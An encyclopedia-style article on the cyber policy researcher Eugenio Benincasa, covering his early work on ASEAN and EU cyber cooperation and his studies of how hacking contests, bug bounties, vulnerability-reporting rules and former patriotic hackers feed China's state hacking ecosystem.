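# Eugenio Benincasa: career and research on China's hacking ecosystem

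## Education, earlier posts and the move to ETH Zurich

Eugenio Benincasa works on cyberdefense as a senior researcher at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university, in its Center for Security Studies (CSS). Benincasa uses open Chinese-language material to study how China builds its capacity to hack other countries' computer systems. In the abstract of a talk at LABScon, a security research conference, Benincasa lists company directories, public business data, job postings, university websites and interviews in obscure publications as sources. This approach reflects Benincasa's view that studying one hacking group or campaign is often not enough, because the capability grows out of wider networks of people, companies, state institutions, markets and incentives. Benincasa makes this argument in *The Full Stack of U.S.-China Cyber Competition* (2026), a book review for the law and security site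 Lawfare.

Some terms recur throughout this work. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. It is a zero-day while the product's maker does not know of it or has not fixed it. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-resourced hacking group, usually linked to a state. Researchers give these groups labels such as APT40 or APT41. Attribution means identifying who carried out a cyber operation and, often, saying so in public. The most important Chinese state bodies in this work are the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence agency, and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry.

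### From Rome to Honolulu

The fullest account of Benincasa's education is the author note in *The role of regional organizations in building cyber resilience* (2020), a working paper for Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu. According to the note, Benincasa took a BA in Politics, Philosophy and Economics at LUISS University in Rome, with a semester at Sciences Po in Paris, and then an MA in International Affairs at Columbia University in New York, concentrating on international security policy. Benincasa also worked as a crime analyst at the New York City Police Department and on the first defence and security policy of Volt Europa, then a new pan-European political movement, and interned at the EU's delegation to the United Nations, in Morgan Stanley's financial crimes unit and at the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies. The author page *Eugenio Benincasa* at the Lowy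 Institute, an Australian think tank, also lists the Columbia degree, the police job and the Volt work, but neither biography gives dates for them.

By June 2020 Benincasa was a resident WSD-Handa Fellow at Pacific Forum in Honolulu. Benincasa still held the fellowship on 17 December 2020, when he moderated Pacific Forum's online event *Indo-Pacific Perspectives on the Application of International Law and Norms in Cyberspace*. According to the author note, Benincasa's research interest in those years was the role of regional organisations in strengthening cybersecurity.

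### Early writing: cybercrime cooperation and "disarmament"

In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to 150 countries within days, and a UN expert group failed to agree on how international law and norms apply in cyberspace. In the 2020 working paper, Benincasa judged a worldwide consensus unrealistic in the short or medium term. He saw more promise in regional organisations, because neighbouring countries tend to share infrastructure, economic ties and attackers, which makes it easier for them to agree on common standards.

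The paper then compares the European Union with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) under four headings, which Benincasa adapted from the EU Institute for Security Studies: regional strategy, institutions for preventing and responding to attacks, harmonised law on cybercrime and privacy, and public awareness. In this comparison, the EU is well ahead. It adopted a cybersecurity strategy in 2013 and its first union-wide cybersecurity law in 2016, and strengthened the mandate of its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in 2019. ASEAN had no strong unifying legal framework, and its ten members differed widely. Singapore was investing heavily, while Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos did not see cyber threats as an imminent danger.

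Many of the paper's eleven recommendations use an EU body or document as a template. ASEAN's police forces would rebuild their data-sharing system along the lines of SIRIUS, a Europol project that helps investigators request evidence from online services. A regional plan for cyber emergencies would draw on the European Commission's. A joint ASEAN-EU privacy framework would follow the EU-US Privacy Shield, which the EU's highest court struck down in July 2020, a month after the paper came out. Copying the EU this closely would be difficult because ASEAN works by consensus and has little of the binding law that the EU's arrangements depend on. Benincasa's solution was the "ASEAN minus X" formula, under which willing members go ahead and the rest may join later. ASEAN had used it mostly for economic matters, but Benincasa cited two security precedents, the conventions on counter-terrorism (2007)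 and human trafficking (2015).

Benincasa narrowed the argument to electronic evidence in two short articles in early 2021. Police investigating an online fraud often need data that a company stores in another country, and the formal way to get it is through a mutual legal assistance treaty, which obliges each party to help with the other's investigations. In *ASEAN needs to enhance cross-border cooperation on cybercrime* (The Strategist, 19 January 2021), Benincasa observed that ASEAN's 2004 treaty lacked provisions that cybercrime cases need, including fast preservation of stored data, access to data across borders and help with collecting traffic data in real time. Benincasa recommended amending the treaty first and drafting a regional cybercrime convention later.

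On 1 February, in an article for the Lowy Institute, Benincasa proposed a mutual legal assistance treaty between the EU and ASEAN as blocs. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, then the only multilateral treaty on cybercrime, could not serve this purpose because the Philippines was the only ASEAN member among the 65 states that had ratified it, and several large countries objected that it infringed their sovereignty. Benincasa acknowledged that legal assistance treaties have a reputation for being slow and complex, but defended them as the only instrument that links the laws of the country requesting evidence with those of the country holding it. The proposal depends on ASEAN members first aligning their cybercrime laws, and both articles describe how far they were from doing so.

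Later in February, Benincasa (2021) turned from crime to cyber weapons in *The Case for Cyber ‘Disarmament’ in the European Union*, published in *The International Spectator*, the journal of the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome. The article starts from the view that a non-proliferation treaty modelled on earlier arms control would run into several difficulties when applied to cyber weapons. Benincasa instead proposed government disclosure processes, which need no treaty. Intelligence agencies and armed forces collect vulnerabilities for their own use, and a disclosure process is a standing procedure for deciding which ones to report to the maker for fixing. Once users install the fix, exploits that depend on the flaw stop working against them, whoever holds those exploits. A state can therefore take weapons out of circulation on its own, which is what the title means by "disarmament".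 Benincasa claimed that this would limit proliferation more effectively than a treaty and would also increase deterrence. Few EU member states had taken steps to set up such a process, and little was known about what the others did with the flaws they held.

The proposal puts the state that adopts it at a disadvantage, because a government can no longer use a flaw once it reports it, while a rival that finds a different flaw can keep it secret and use it. Five years later, Benincasa (2026) returned to the idea in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He made a more modest claim, writing that disclosure "does not eliminate cyber capabilities" but shortens the time in which attackers can use a flaw, changes incentives and lowers the general risk.

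This early work rarely mentions China. The 2020 paper mentions APT40, a Chinese group accused of spying on Southeast Asian countries that matter to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It does so only in a survey of threats that also covers North Korea and ordinary criminals. The two cybercrime articles mention China, if at all, only as one of the countries that did not join the Budapest Convention.

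### CSS and the Cyberdefense Project

After Honolulu, Benincasa worked in Rome as a cyber threat analyst at the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the Italian prime minister's office. Benincasa's profile pages at China Observers and RUSI, a London defence think tank, list the post without dates. The biographies from early 2021 do not mention it, and Benincasa's first CSS publication came out in 2023, so the Rome job probably fell between the two.

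CSS has published Benincasa's long reports through its Cyberdefense Project, which produces the series *CSS Cyberdefense Reports*. Jakob Bund was project lead for cyberdefense at CSS from 2020 to 2022, according to *Jakob Bund*, a biography from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP). Stefan Soesanto held the position in 2023, according to *Stefan Soesanto*, a Swiss Cyber Storm conference biography from that year. Soesanto, like Benincasa a former Pacific Forum fellow, was then working mainly on the war in Ukraine and on Ukrainian hacktivist groups, so the project covers much more than China. Benincasa is a researcher and author, and the biographies mention no management post. In May 2026 SIPRI's author note still listed Benincasa as Senior Cyber Defense Researcher at CSS. Benincasa also holds a fellowship at Virtual Routes, a cyber policy organisation.

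### The 2023 paper on attribution

Benincasa's first CSS publication was *Making Cyber Attribution More Transparent* (2023), a short paper in the series *CSS Policy Perspectives*. According to the summary on ETH Zurich's repository page *Eugenio Benincasa*, it argues that governments naming the perpetrators of cyber operations should follow the example of Intrusion Truth and back their statements with open-source intelligence (evidence from publicly available material).

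Intrusion Truth is an anonymous group that has been active online since 2017 and publishes the names of people and companies it believes to be hacking for the Chinese state. According to *China’s Ministry of State Security likely role in cyber attacks* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer emergency team, CERT-EU, the group was trying to show that regional offices of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) create companies, which then hire teams of hackers. CyberScoop's *Latest ‘Intrusion Truth’ data dump peels back layers on Chinese front companies* describes one case in which the group searched for job advertisements that asked for offensive hacking skills. It found several companies in the southern province of Hainan using the same wording, and took this as a sign that they were fronts. In *Intrusion Truth*, an interview with the newsletter Zero Day, the group said it wanted to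 go further than most threat researchers and unmask individual hackers, to show that the MSS cannot protect their identities. It added that the Chinese internet is full of useful information and easier to get into than most people think.

The case for doing something similar in government is that the public normally has to take attribution on trust. A security company's evidence is often in its customers' data, and a government's is often in classified intelligence, so neither can publish it and the accused state can deny everything without consequence. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy forum, similarly argues that states should release enough evidence for other states, companies and academics to cross-check the claim. The contributor compares this to rulemaking, where regulators have to publish the record behind a new rule, and says that having to give reasons makes decisions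 more accurate as well as more legitimate.

Intelligence agencies object that publishing evidence can show the other side how they obtained it, and the other side will then close off the source, whether that is an intercepted server or an informant. Open-source evidence avoids much of this problem, because a job advertisement that anyone could have read does not expose an informant. But once hackers learn that their job advertisements gave them away, they stop posting them, and the next investigator has less to work with. Public evidence may also establish that a company is an MSS front without linking it to the particular break-in under discussion, and an agency may need to keep the evidence for that link secret.

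Intrusion Truth also has problems as a model for governments. Some of its evidence was never public. According to Zero Day's *Unmasking China's State Hackers*, the group identified one person from credit card statements supplied by an unnamed source at the Bank of China, and used Uber receipts to show another travelling to and from an MSS site. It has also named people whom the United States has neither indicted nor sanctioned. A government that publicly names someone as a spy bears much more responsibility for mistakes than an anonymous blog, which can accept occasionally being wrong about a private individual.

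Other writers leave governments more discretion. Egloff and Smeets, both then at CSS, describe public attribution in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2023) as a complex process in which a state must weigh competing considerations. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", with states substantiating their claims while withholding some information for strategic reasons. Benincasa's proposal is compatible with both if open-source evidence supplements the classified case. A government would still decide based on everything it knows, and would publish the part that outsiders can verify. If the proposal instead means that governments should accuse only when public evidence is sufficient, it would prevent them from making many correct accusations.

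### The turn to China

The attribution paper addresses governments in general, but its example is Intrusion Truth, a group that hunts Chinese hackers, largely on the Chinese internet. Benincasa's next two CSS publications in ETH Zurich's repository are entirely about China. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024) covers hacking contests and bug bounties, and *Before Vegas* (2025) covers the patriotic hackers of the 1990s and 2000s. His older interests carried over. In 2021 he was asking what European governments do with the vulnerabilities they hold, and by 2024 he was asking how the Chinese state obtains them. The type of evidence changed more than the subject did. The ASEAN papers rest on treaties, strategies and consultancy reports, whereas the China reports draw on the kind of scattered public traces that Intrusion Truth had shown to be useful.

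The RUSI and China Observers biographies list Benincasa's posts in order but give no reasons for the change, so any link between the Rome job, the attribution paper and the China research is guesswork. In 2020 the Pacific Forum note described Benincasa as fluent in Italian, English, French and Spanish, and did not mention Chinese. The two later biographies do not indicate whether Benincasa has since learned Chinese or works with translators or translation software, which bears on the later reports.

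## How hacking contests and bug bounties supply the Chinese state with software flaws

In his first long report on China, *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024), Benincasa argues that China's security agencies get zero-day flaws from civilian researchers, who look for them to win prizes and build careers. The agencies then pass the flaws to private contractors, who carry out the break-ins. Intrusion Truth and US indictments had already exposed contractors, and in 2023 the analysts Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso had explained how flaws found at private companies reach the MSS. In February 2024 an unknown person posted the internal files of i-SOON, a Shanghai hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers who find the flaws had received much less attention, although many of them compete in public.

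Benincasa traced them through contest results and through the credits that companies publish in their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. He downloaded 7,870 Microsoft entries going back to 2016. Google's Android list had no download option, so he built a spreadsheet of 3,750 entries. For Apple, he used 6,167 entries that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had compiled for an earlier report. The Apple entries stop in January 2022. He marked every entry as Chinese or not Chinese, counting doubtful cases as not Chinese. He also interviewed a few people who know the Chinese contests and reporting system from the inside, and kept them anonymous.

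The lists are good evidence of who reports flaws to three American companies, because researchers want the credit and the money. But about 14% of the reports from 2017 to 2023 were anonymous, and the lists leave out researchers who sell flaws privately or give them only to the state.

### From Pwn2Own to the Tianfu Cup

Pwn2Own is an exploit contest, held in Vancouver since 2007, in which teams break into fully updated products for cash. The flaws are reported to the products' makers so they can fix them. Chinese teams entered in 2013 and, according to Benincasa's figures for the main contest, were winning most of the money within four years.

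| Year | Won by Chinese teams | Total paid out | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $115,000 | $850,000 | 13% |
| 2015 | $235,000 | $557,000 | 42% |
| 2016 | $315,000 | $460,000 | 68% |
| 2017 | $665,000 | $833,000 | 79% |

Keen Team alone won the whole Chinese share in 2014. By 2017 Chinese teams held the top five places. One was from the security company Qihoo 360 and three were from the internet company Tencent, which had absorbed Keen Team. Some of the rise therefore reflects how many teams two rich companies entered, as well as how good those teams were.

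In September 2017 Qihoo 360's chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, criticised Chinese researchers for competing abroad. According to the security news site Threatpost, Zhou called their winnings "imaginary" and wanted the researchers and their knowledge to stay in China, because a flaw loses its strategic value once it is public. Late that year the government instructed Chaitin, a Beijing security company that had just competed at Pwn2Own, to stop entering international contests. In 2018 the government barred Chinese researchers from such contests. Benincasa gives this sequence of events but no evidence that Zhou's remarks prompted the ban.

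The Tianfu Cup, a Chinese equivalent of Pwn2Own, opened in Chengdu that November with $1 million in prizes. Only Chinese teams take part, and until 2021 they mostly attacked Western products. Its sponsors have included Qihoo 360, Huawei and Qi An Xin, a security company that split off from Qihoo 360 in 2019.

Nobody tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel at Pwn2Own in 2022 or 2023, which ended a 15-year run of attacks on Apple products there. In his summary, Benincasa confidently attributes this to the absence of Chinese teams, but in the chapter he writes only that it could be the reason. The explanation is plausible because several of those teams specialised in phones, but he does not test it against other explanations, such as the size of the prizes.

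### How a reported flaw can reach the MSS

China introduced rules on reporting vulnerabilities in September 2021. Benincasa (2024) explains in *From World Champions to State Assets*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, that organisations doing business in China must report any zero-day to the authorities within 48 hours. The article originally said this duty fell on researchers, but was later corrected. The reports go to a platform that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees. According to Cary and Del Rosso's research, the ministry then makes them available to the MSS and to bodies linked to the military.

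Companies can also voluntarily supply flaws to the MSS more directly, through the ministry's own vulnerability database, CNNVD. Those that do can become its "technical support units". The more flaws a company supplies each year, the higher its tier. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 such companies, which together supplied at least 1,955 vulnerabilities, at least 141 of them critical. Only 29 are in the top tier. They include Qihoo 360, Tencent, Ant Group, Sangfor and Cyber Kunlun, all of which employ researchers who rank high in the American bug bounty lists.

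The legal duty and the partnerships are well documented, but the evidence that the MSS then picks out flaws for its own operations is weaker. Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, concluded in 2017 that the MSS assesses critical flaws for intelligence use before the database publishes them. Benincasa writes only that the flaws Chinese researchers find in Western products are "likely" shared with government agencies.

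In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a logging tool used across the internet, and reported it to the tool's makers without first telling the government. The industry ministry punished Alibaba Cloud by suspending its information-sharing arrangement with the company. Benincasa contrasts this with the treatment of Pinduoduo, an online retailer that had about 100 staff looking for Android flaws it could use to spy on its users. The rules forbid this, but Pinduoduo faced no penalty. He concludes that the government puts pressure on researchers while tolerating companies whose spying may be useful to the state.

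Benincasa found no drop in Chinese reports to American companies, though one would be expected if the rules were diverting flaws away from the software's makers. Chinese researchers sent Android about 19 reports a month both before and after the start of 2021, and their reports to Microsoft rose from 18 a month to 22. China's share of all reports to Microsoft fell from 27% to 18%, but mainly because everyone else reported more. Reports to Apple also rose, from 6 a month to 11, but most of the later Apple period falls before the rules took effect, so the Apple figures are weak evidence about the rules' effect.

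These findings do not fit well with the report's opening claim that Chinese agencies have "exclusive access" to the flaws. Benincasa thinks researchers probably report to both the state and the maker. If so, the state gains time to use a flaw before the maker issues a fix and customers install it. VMware, an American software company, needed nearly four months to fix flaws that Chinese teams had demonstrated at the 2021 Tianfu Cup. When it released the fixes, it said the researchers had reported the flaws to the government, as Chinese law required, but it later retracted the statement.

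Benincasa does not claim to know why Chinese operations succeed so often against products whose makers receive so many flaw reports from China. The hackers may be using flaws other than the reported ones, customers may be slow to install fixes, or the victims' security may be poor. If slow patching is the main reason, the reporting rules matter less than his argument suggests, because hackers can still exploit a flaw after it becomes public.

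### Researchers and contractors

Benincasa divides the people in this system into elite researchers and contracted hackers. The elite researchers work for well-known companies, win contests and collect bug bounties, and there is usually no clear evidence connecting them personally to state operations. The contracted hackers avoid publicity and carry out the intrusions. i-SOON is the best-documented example. Leaked contracts covering eight years show that it aimed to take data from at least 20 foreign governments and territories. It sometimes stole data on request and sometimes stole it first, then looked for an agency to buy it.

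In this account, the security agencies collect flaws from the researchers and pass them to the contractors. This arrangement protects the researchers' reputations. Some researchers may not know how their work is used, and some may object to it. He Qidan, a celebrated Pwn2Own competitor, reportedly lost his job as Pinduoduo's head of security after refusing to carry out illegal hacking, and leading figures in Chinese security publicly supported him. Benincasa does not assume that they would also refuse a request framed as national security.

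The companies are more closely linked than the individuals. Winnona Bernsen of Margin Research, who analysed the i-SOON files, found that Qihoo 360 had sold i-SOON personal data about its antivirus customers. In the same files, Qi An Xin appears as i-SOON's main contractor, a competitor and a possible investor. Benincasa suggests that the contractors' absence from contests and bounty lists could mean they are less skilled at attacking Apple, Google and Microsoft products, but he calls the evidence for this thin, and the contractors may just prefer not to be seen.

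The most direct evidence that flaws pass from one group to the other is a conversation in the i-SOON chat logs, in which the company's chief executive, Wu Haibo, discussed whether i-SOON could get flaws from the 2021 Tianfu Cup. According to the logs, the flaws had gone to the public security bureau in Jiangsu province, and "the Ministry will give it to Jiangsu every year". Insurance Journal (2025) describes the same logs as mentioning a request to the MPS for zero-days from the contest. The logs show that people in the business thought the system worked this way, but not that i-SOON received and used a particular flaw.

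It is also unclear which ministry they meant. Public security bureaus belong to the MPS, but Benincasa thinks they probably meant the MSS, which often uses the police as cover. *Adam Kozy Testimony* (Kozy, 2022), a statement to a US congressional commission, lists cover from the MPS among the MSS's advantages. Kozy also described hackers working for the MSS's Jiangsu branch from police buildings. This makes Benincasa's reading possible, but the chat also makes sense if taken literally, and the MPS's later role in the Tianfu Cup supports that reading.

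Uren (2024) judged the evidence that contests feed talent and exploits to state-backed espionage "compelling" in *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers*, published in the newsletter Seriously Risky Business. He credited Benincasa with bringing together material that had come out over several years, and described the Chinese system as more deliberately built than the American one, which grew without central direction. He was more careful about the chat logs, and presented the Tianfu Cup route as something i-SOON's employees believed. Individual Chinese researchers had told the newsletter that they wanted to improve security worldwide and were not motivated by nationalism.

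### One flaw, from the contest to its victims

The best example of a contest exploit being used in a hacking operation comes from the first Tianfu Cup, in November 2018. Zhao Qixun, a Qihoo 360 researcher, won $200,000 there for taking control of an up-to-date iPhone with an attack called Chaos. Shortly afterwards, hackers began using Chaos to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from China's Xinjiang region, and continued until Apple issued a fix in January 2019. Google described the wider campaign against iPhones that August, and in September Apple confirmed that its targets were Uyghurs.

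How Zhao's attack reached the hackers is unknown. US officials believed it came from the contest, according to the MIT Technology Review investigation excerpted in Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*. Zhao denied any involvement and told the magazine that he could not remember who had received the code after his win. He also suggested that the hackers probably used it after Apple's fix, but Threatpost points out that Google and Apple both documented earlier use.

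Chaos therefore supports part of Benincasa's account. A civilian found the flaws, and within weeks hackers were using them against people whom the Chinese state persecutes. But this happened almost three years before the reporting rules, so the rules cannot explain it. Nobody has publicly identified a contractor behind the attacks either. The case shows that a contest can supply a hacking operation, but not which official, if any, passed the code on.

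In a later case, when the rules were already in force, hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, three days after a team demonstrated it at the October 2021 Tianfu Cup. Benincasa takes the short interval as a sign that the hackers had early access. Three days is very little time to build an attack from scratch, but again nobody has shown who supplied it.

In the two cases Uren knows of in which hackers quickly used flaws shown at a contest or conference, the victims were Uyghurs and Hong Kong democracy groups, which the Communist Party treats as threats to its rule. The 2023 Tianfu Cup added many Chinese office programs to its targets. Testing them makes sense as defence, since China wants to replace foreign software, but the two cases led Uren to point out that the same flaws would also help the security services watch people inside China.

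### A small elite or sheer numbers?

In 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray warned that China's hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all those staff worked only on China. Benincasa replied in War on the Rocks that the figure doesn't show how much China relies on a small pool of elite researchers to find weaknesses in American products.

In his data, a few researchers account for a large share of the flaws reported from China. Yuki Chen reported 215 flaws to Microsoft between 2017 and 2020 as a member of Qihoo 360's Vulcan team, and another 197 from 2021 to 2023, after moving to the new company Cyber Kunlun. Each total was about a quarter of all Chinese reports to Microsoft in that period. On Android, the phone maker OPPO supplied 300 of China's 680 reports between 2021 and 2023, and one researcher, Han Zinuo, made the vast majority of those. Sangfor's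 Peng Zhiniang contributed to 69 of the company's 74 reports to Microsoft.

When these people changed jobs, their old employers' totals fell and their new employers' rose. Benincasa attributes Qihoo 360's decline both to researchers leaving and to US sanctions, since the US government blacklisted the company in May 2020, around the time many of them left. The sanctions may explain that decline, but the rise of Cyber Kunlun and OPPO tracks the moves of individual researchers in the data and is harder to attribute to anything else.

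According to the report, China supplied 56% of Android flaws from 2017 to 2020, but the report's own counts, 916 from China and 955 from elsewhere, give 49%. The headline finding that China supplied 27% of all reports to the three companies between 2017 and 2023 matches the counts.

A more serious problem is that Benincasa has no comparison group. He sorted the reports into Chinese and non-Chinese but studied individuals only in the Chinese group. Flaw-finding may be just as concentrated among a few people in the United States or Europe, in which case the concentration comes from the nature of the work and is little evidence about China. His figures also measure flaws that researchers reported so that companies could fix them. Nobody has matched Chen's or Han's reports to flaws that Chinese state hackers used, so their importance to American security is much better established than their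 importance to Chinese espionage.

Wray's ratio is also a poor measure of the balance. It counts only FBI staff for the United States, omitting the military and intelligence agencies, and does not define who counts as a Chinese hacker. But it concerns the people who carry out and investigate intrusions, whereas Benincasa writes about the people who find flaws. A handful of researchers can supply a flaw that works against thousands of organisations. Breaking into those organisations, sorting the stolen data and finding a buyer for it takes a large workforce, and in Benincasa's model contractors do this work. The evidence supports the claim that a few people account for much of China's visible flaw-finding, but it does not show that they matter more than the larger workforce behind them.

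### Microsoft's early warnings

In July 2025 Benincasa, Cary and Mei Danowski examined how the Chinese state could learn about flaws found elsewhere through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). They published the analysis in Natto Thoughts, a newsletter on Chinese cybersecurity that Danowski writes for. Microsoft explains that MAPP gives security companies guidance on detecting attacks ahead of its monthly release of fixes, which lets them protect their customers sooner. TWiT's *Chinese Firms in Microsoft's Inner Circle*, a summary of a podcast discussion of the analysis, describes the central concern as a practice that made sense in a more cooperative world but now carries security risks.

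VenusTech, NSFOCUS and Qi An Xin have all been MAPP partners, and Benincasa's 2024 report lists all three as top-tier suppliers of flaws to the MSS. A company in both programmes gets advance details of flaws from Microsoft while it has a standing relationship with an intelligence agency that wants them. This is a conflict of interest, though it does not prove that any of the three passed anything on. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), Danowski described VenusTech and NSFOCUS as old companies with large global businesses, and considered them a reasonable choice for MAPP as long as they were not under sanctions.

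Microsoft changed MAPP the same month, while it was investigating whether a leak from the programme had helped hackers exploit flaws in its SharePoint software. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), Microsoft limited access for partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access* reported that some Chinese companies would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Microsoft did not name the companies. Because the restriction depends on a country's law, Microsoft could impose it without accusing any partner of the leak.

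### The Tianfu Cup returns under the police

The Tianfu Cup did not take place in 2024 or 2025. It returned on 29 and 30 January 2026 under the MPS, whereas the organisers listed in 2023 had been 17 companies. Benincasa analysed its return for Natto Thoughts. The 2026 targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11, Chrome, Safari and VMware's ESXi, along with Chinese products such as a Xiaomi phone, according to VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*. In 2024 Benincasa had expected Chinese contests to move away from Western products, but the 2026 Tianfu Cup still targeted them.

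The organisers announced the contest less than two weeks beforehand and soon deleted a post about it on X. They blocked access to the website from outside China, and the site went offline afterwards. No results appeared. The prize pool was 1 million yuan, about $140,000, whereas competitors in 2021 had earned $1.9 million. Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* also gives the $1.9 million figure.

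The police ministry's leading role makes it more plausible that the state receives what competitors demonstrate, and gives less reason to read "Ministry" in the i-SOON chats as a disguise for the MSS. The small prize pool is harder to explain. In 2021 a single iPhone attack won $300,000, more than twice the entire 2026 pool, so a researcher with a comparable attack on the iPhone 17 had little financial reason to bring it to Chengdu. The ministry may have offered other rewards or pressured companies to take part, or the best researchers may have stayed away. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell which.

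## How China's hackers are formed, from 1990s forums to training exercises

The oldest of China's star researchers and contractors learned to hack when the country had few university courses in security and almost no hacking contests. In the CSS report *Before Vegas*, Benincasa (2025) traces prominent figures behind five Chinese hacking groups (APT17, APT27, APT41, Flax Typhoon and Red Hotel) to the "red hackers", or Honkers, a community of patriotic hackers who met on online forums from the mid-1990s through the 2000s.

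### The red hackers and the Red 40

China connected to the global internet in 1994, and most young people could first get online and experiment at universities. According to *Fellows Feature*, an article on Chinese hacktivists, hacktivism began in 1997 in large groups under well-known leaders such as Lin Yong ("Lion"), Gong Yu ("Goodwell") and Wan Tao ("Eagle"). Many groups wanted to protect China from cyberattacks or retaliate for slights against it. Between 1998 and 2001, the Green Army, the Honker Union, the China Eagle Union and others fought "cyber wars" against targets in countries including the United States, Taiwan and Japan.

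In *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China’s Cyber Ecosystem*, a RUSI commentary summarising the report, Benincasa treats these campaigns as a substitute for formal training. Members taught themselves by trial and error, often by probing real targets. Thousands of people used the forums, but small inner circles did the technical work. The 40 people at the centre of the report, whom he calls the Red 40, came out of those circles. He describes them as technically advanced and influential, and credits them with laying the foundations of China's security industry. He judged who mattered knowing how their careers had turned out, and the commentary gives no formal threshold for inclusion.

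In a 2025 companion article for Natto Thoughts, Benincasa argued that patriotic hacking was widespread but talent was scarce. Membership figures are a poor guide to skill. The Honker Union supposedly had more than 80,000 members at its height, though the security company ReliaQuest doubts that number. The list of 40 can't measure how scarce talent was either, because its length depends on Benincasa's criteria for inclusion.

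### From forum to company

The groups began to break up in the late 2000s. Leaders quarrelled, and members who had joined as students needed jobs. The authorities had also become wary of the groups. Christopher Tong, a scholar at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, explains in Domino Theory that patriotic hackers gave the government skills and deniability but complicated its foreign policy when they went too far. After a 2009 amendment to the criminal law outlawed unauthorised intrusions and the distribution of hacking tools, hackers were arrested and forums closed.

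China's internet companies were growing fast at the same time. Some of the Red 40 founded security companies, including NSFOCUS and Knownsec. Others joined established ones such as VenusTech and Topsec, or built security teams at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Large-scale funding came only after 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance convinced Beijing to spend more on security. Members of the Red 40 later led Tencent's Keen Lab and Xuanwu Lab, which became known worldwide for finding security flaws.

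The elite researchers and the contractors, whom Benincasa's 2024 report treats as separate groups, partly come from the same small circle. Among the contractors, he names Tan Dailin ("wicked rose"), Zeng Xiaoyong ("envymask") and Zhou Shuai ("coldface"), who moved from the forums to front companies that spied for government security agencies and became central to groups such as APT41, APT17 and APT27. Wu Haibo ("shutdown") and Chen Cheng ("lengmo") led i-SOON. Many of these people knew one another, and Benincasa thinks their friendships help explain how tools and talent move between hacking groups. If he is right, a shared tool may only reflect a friendship between two hackers, and investigators should be careful about treating it as a sign of shared command.

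Cai Jingjing, who was one of the Red 40 under the name "cbird", went on to head Integrity Tech, a Beijing company that leads China's market for cybersecurity training with a 20.4% share. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had taken control of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, which it said Integrity Tech ran in connection with Flax Typhoon. That group had attacked critical infrastructure, companies, media outlets and universities in the United States, Taiwan and elsewhere. In a joint advisory, American agencies accused the company of compromising hundreds of thousands of internet-connected devices since 2021, with more than 260,000 affected by June 2024. The US sanctioned the company in early 2025.

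Cai's forum name and position at the company are biographical facts. The link to Flax Typhoon is something the US government alleges, and it can issue advisories and sanctions without proving its case at trial. The FBI got technical evidence from seizing the botnet that an ordinary accusation lacks, so the case against the company is fairly strong. The case against Cai personally is weaker, because heading a company doesn't show that Cai ordered a particular intrusion.

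Benincasa distinguishes businesses like Integrity Tech from front companies, which do little commercial work and exist mainly as cover. A business has customers and profits, and can hire and invest on a larger scale than a front can. Knownsec may be another example. In November 2025, an unknown person posted what appeared to be its internal files, and DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) treats them as further evidence of contractor-driven espionage. The analysis is based on images of 65 documents from a much larger alleged leak.

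In a second Natto Thoughts article from 2025, Benincasa argued that the red hackers also passed on the belief that to defend a system, you have to know how to attack it. This idea spread from 1990s hacker culture into the industry, where companies now sell "attack-defence" skills, and it can be clearly traced through the people who founded those companies. But security testers in many countries work on the same principle, and China also borrowed from abroad. A bureau of the MSS translated and republished parts of an American report on cybersecurity competitions in 2017. So Chinese companies might well have adopted the idea without the red hackers, though perhaps later.

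### Counting the contests

The generation after the Red 40 trained in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), where teams solve set hacking problems or attack each other's systems while defending their own. Most CTFs use known flaws in a closed environment, unlike exploit contests such as the Tianfu Cup. In *Capture the (red) flag* (Atlantic Council, October 2024), Cary and Benincasa compiled a public database of Chinese CTFs.

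They drew mainly on three websites that list contests, and added material from blogs, GitHub and WeChat. They left out contests that a university held only for its own students, contests for product ideas, and foreign events with no Chinese organiser. They found 129 separate contests held since 2004, 54 of them annual: 51 CTFs, two exploit contests and one that combines both.

Most of the 54 competitions attract between a few hundred and 2,000 participants a year. The largest is the Wangding Cup, run by the MPS. Cary and Benincasa put participation in its best year at more than 35,000 in one place and more than 50,000 in another. All the attendance figures are rough. The totals count entries, so a student who competes four years in a row counts four times. Where a source gave only the number of teams, Cary and Benincasa assumed four members each, and they filled in missing years with the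 average of the other years.

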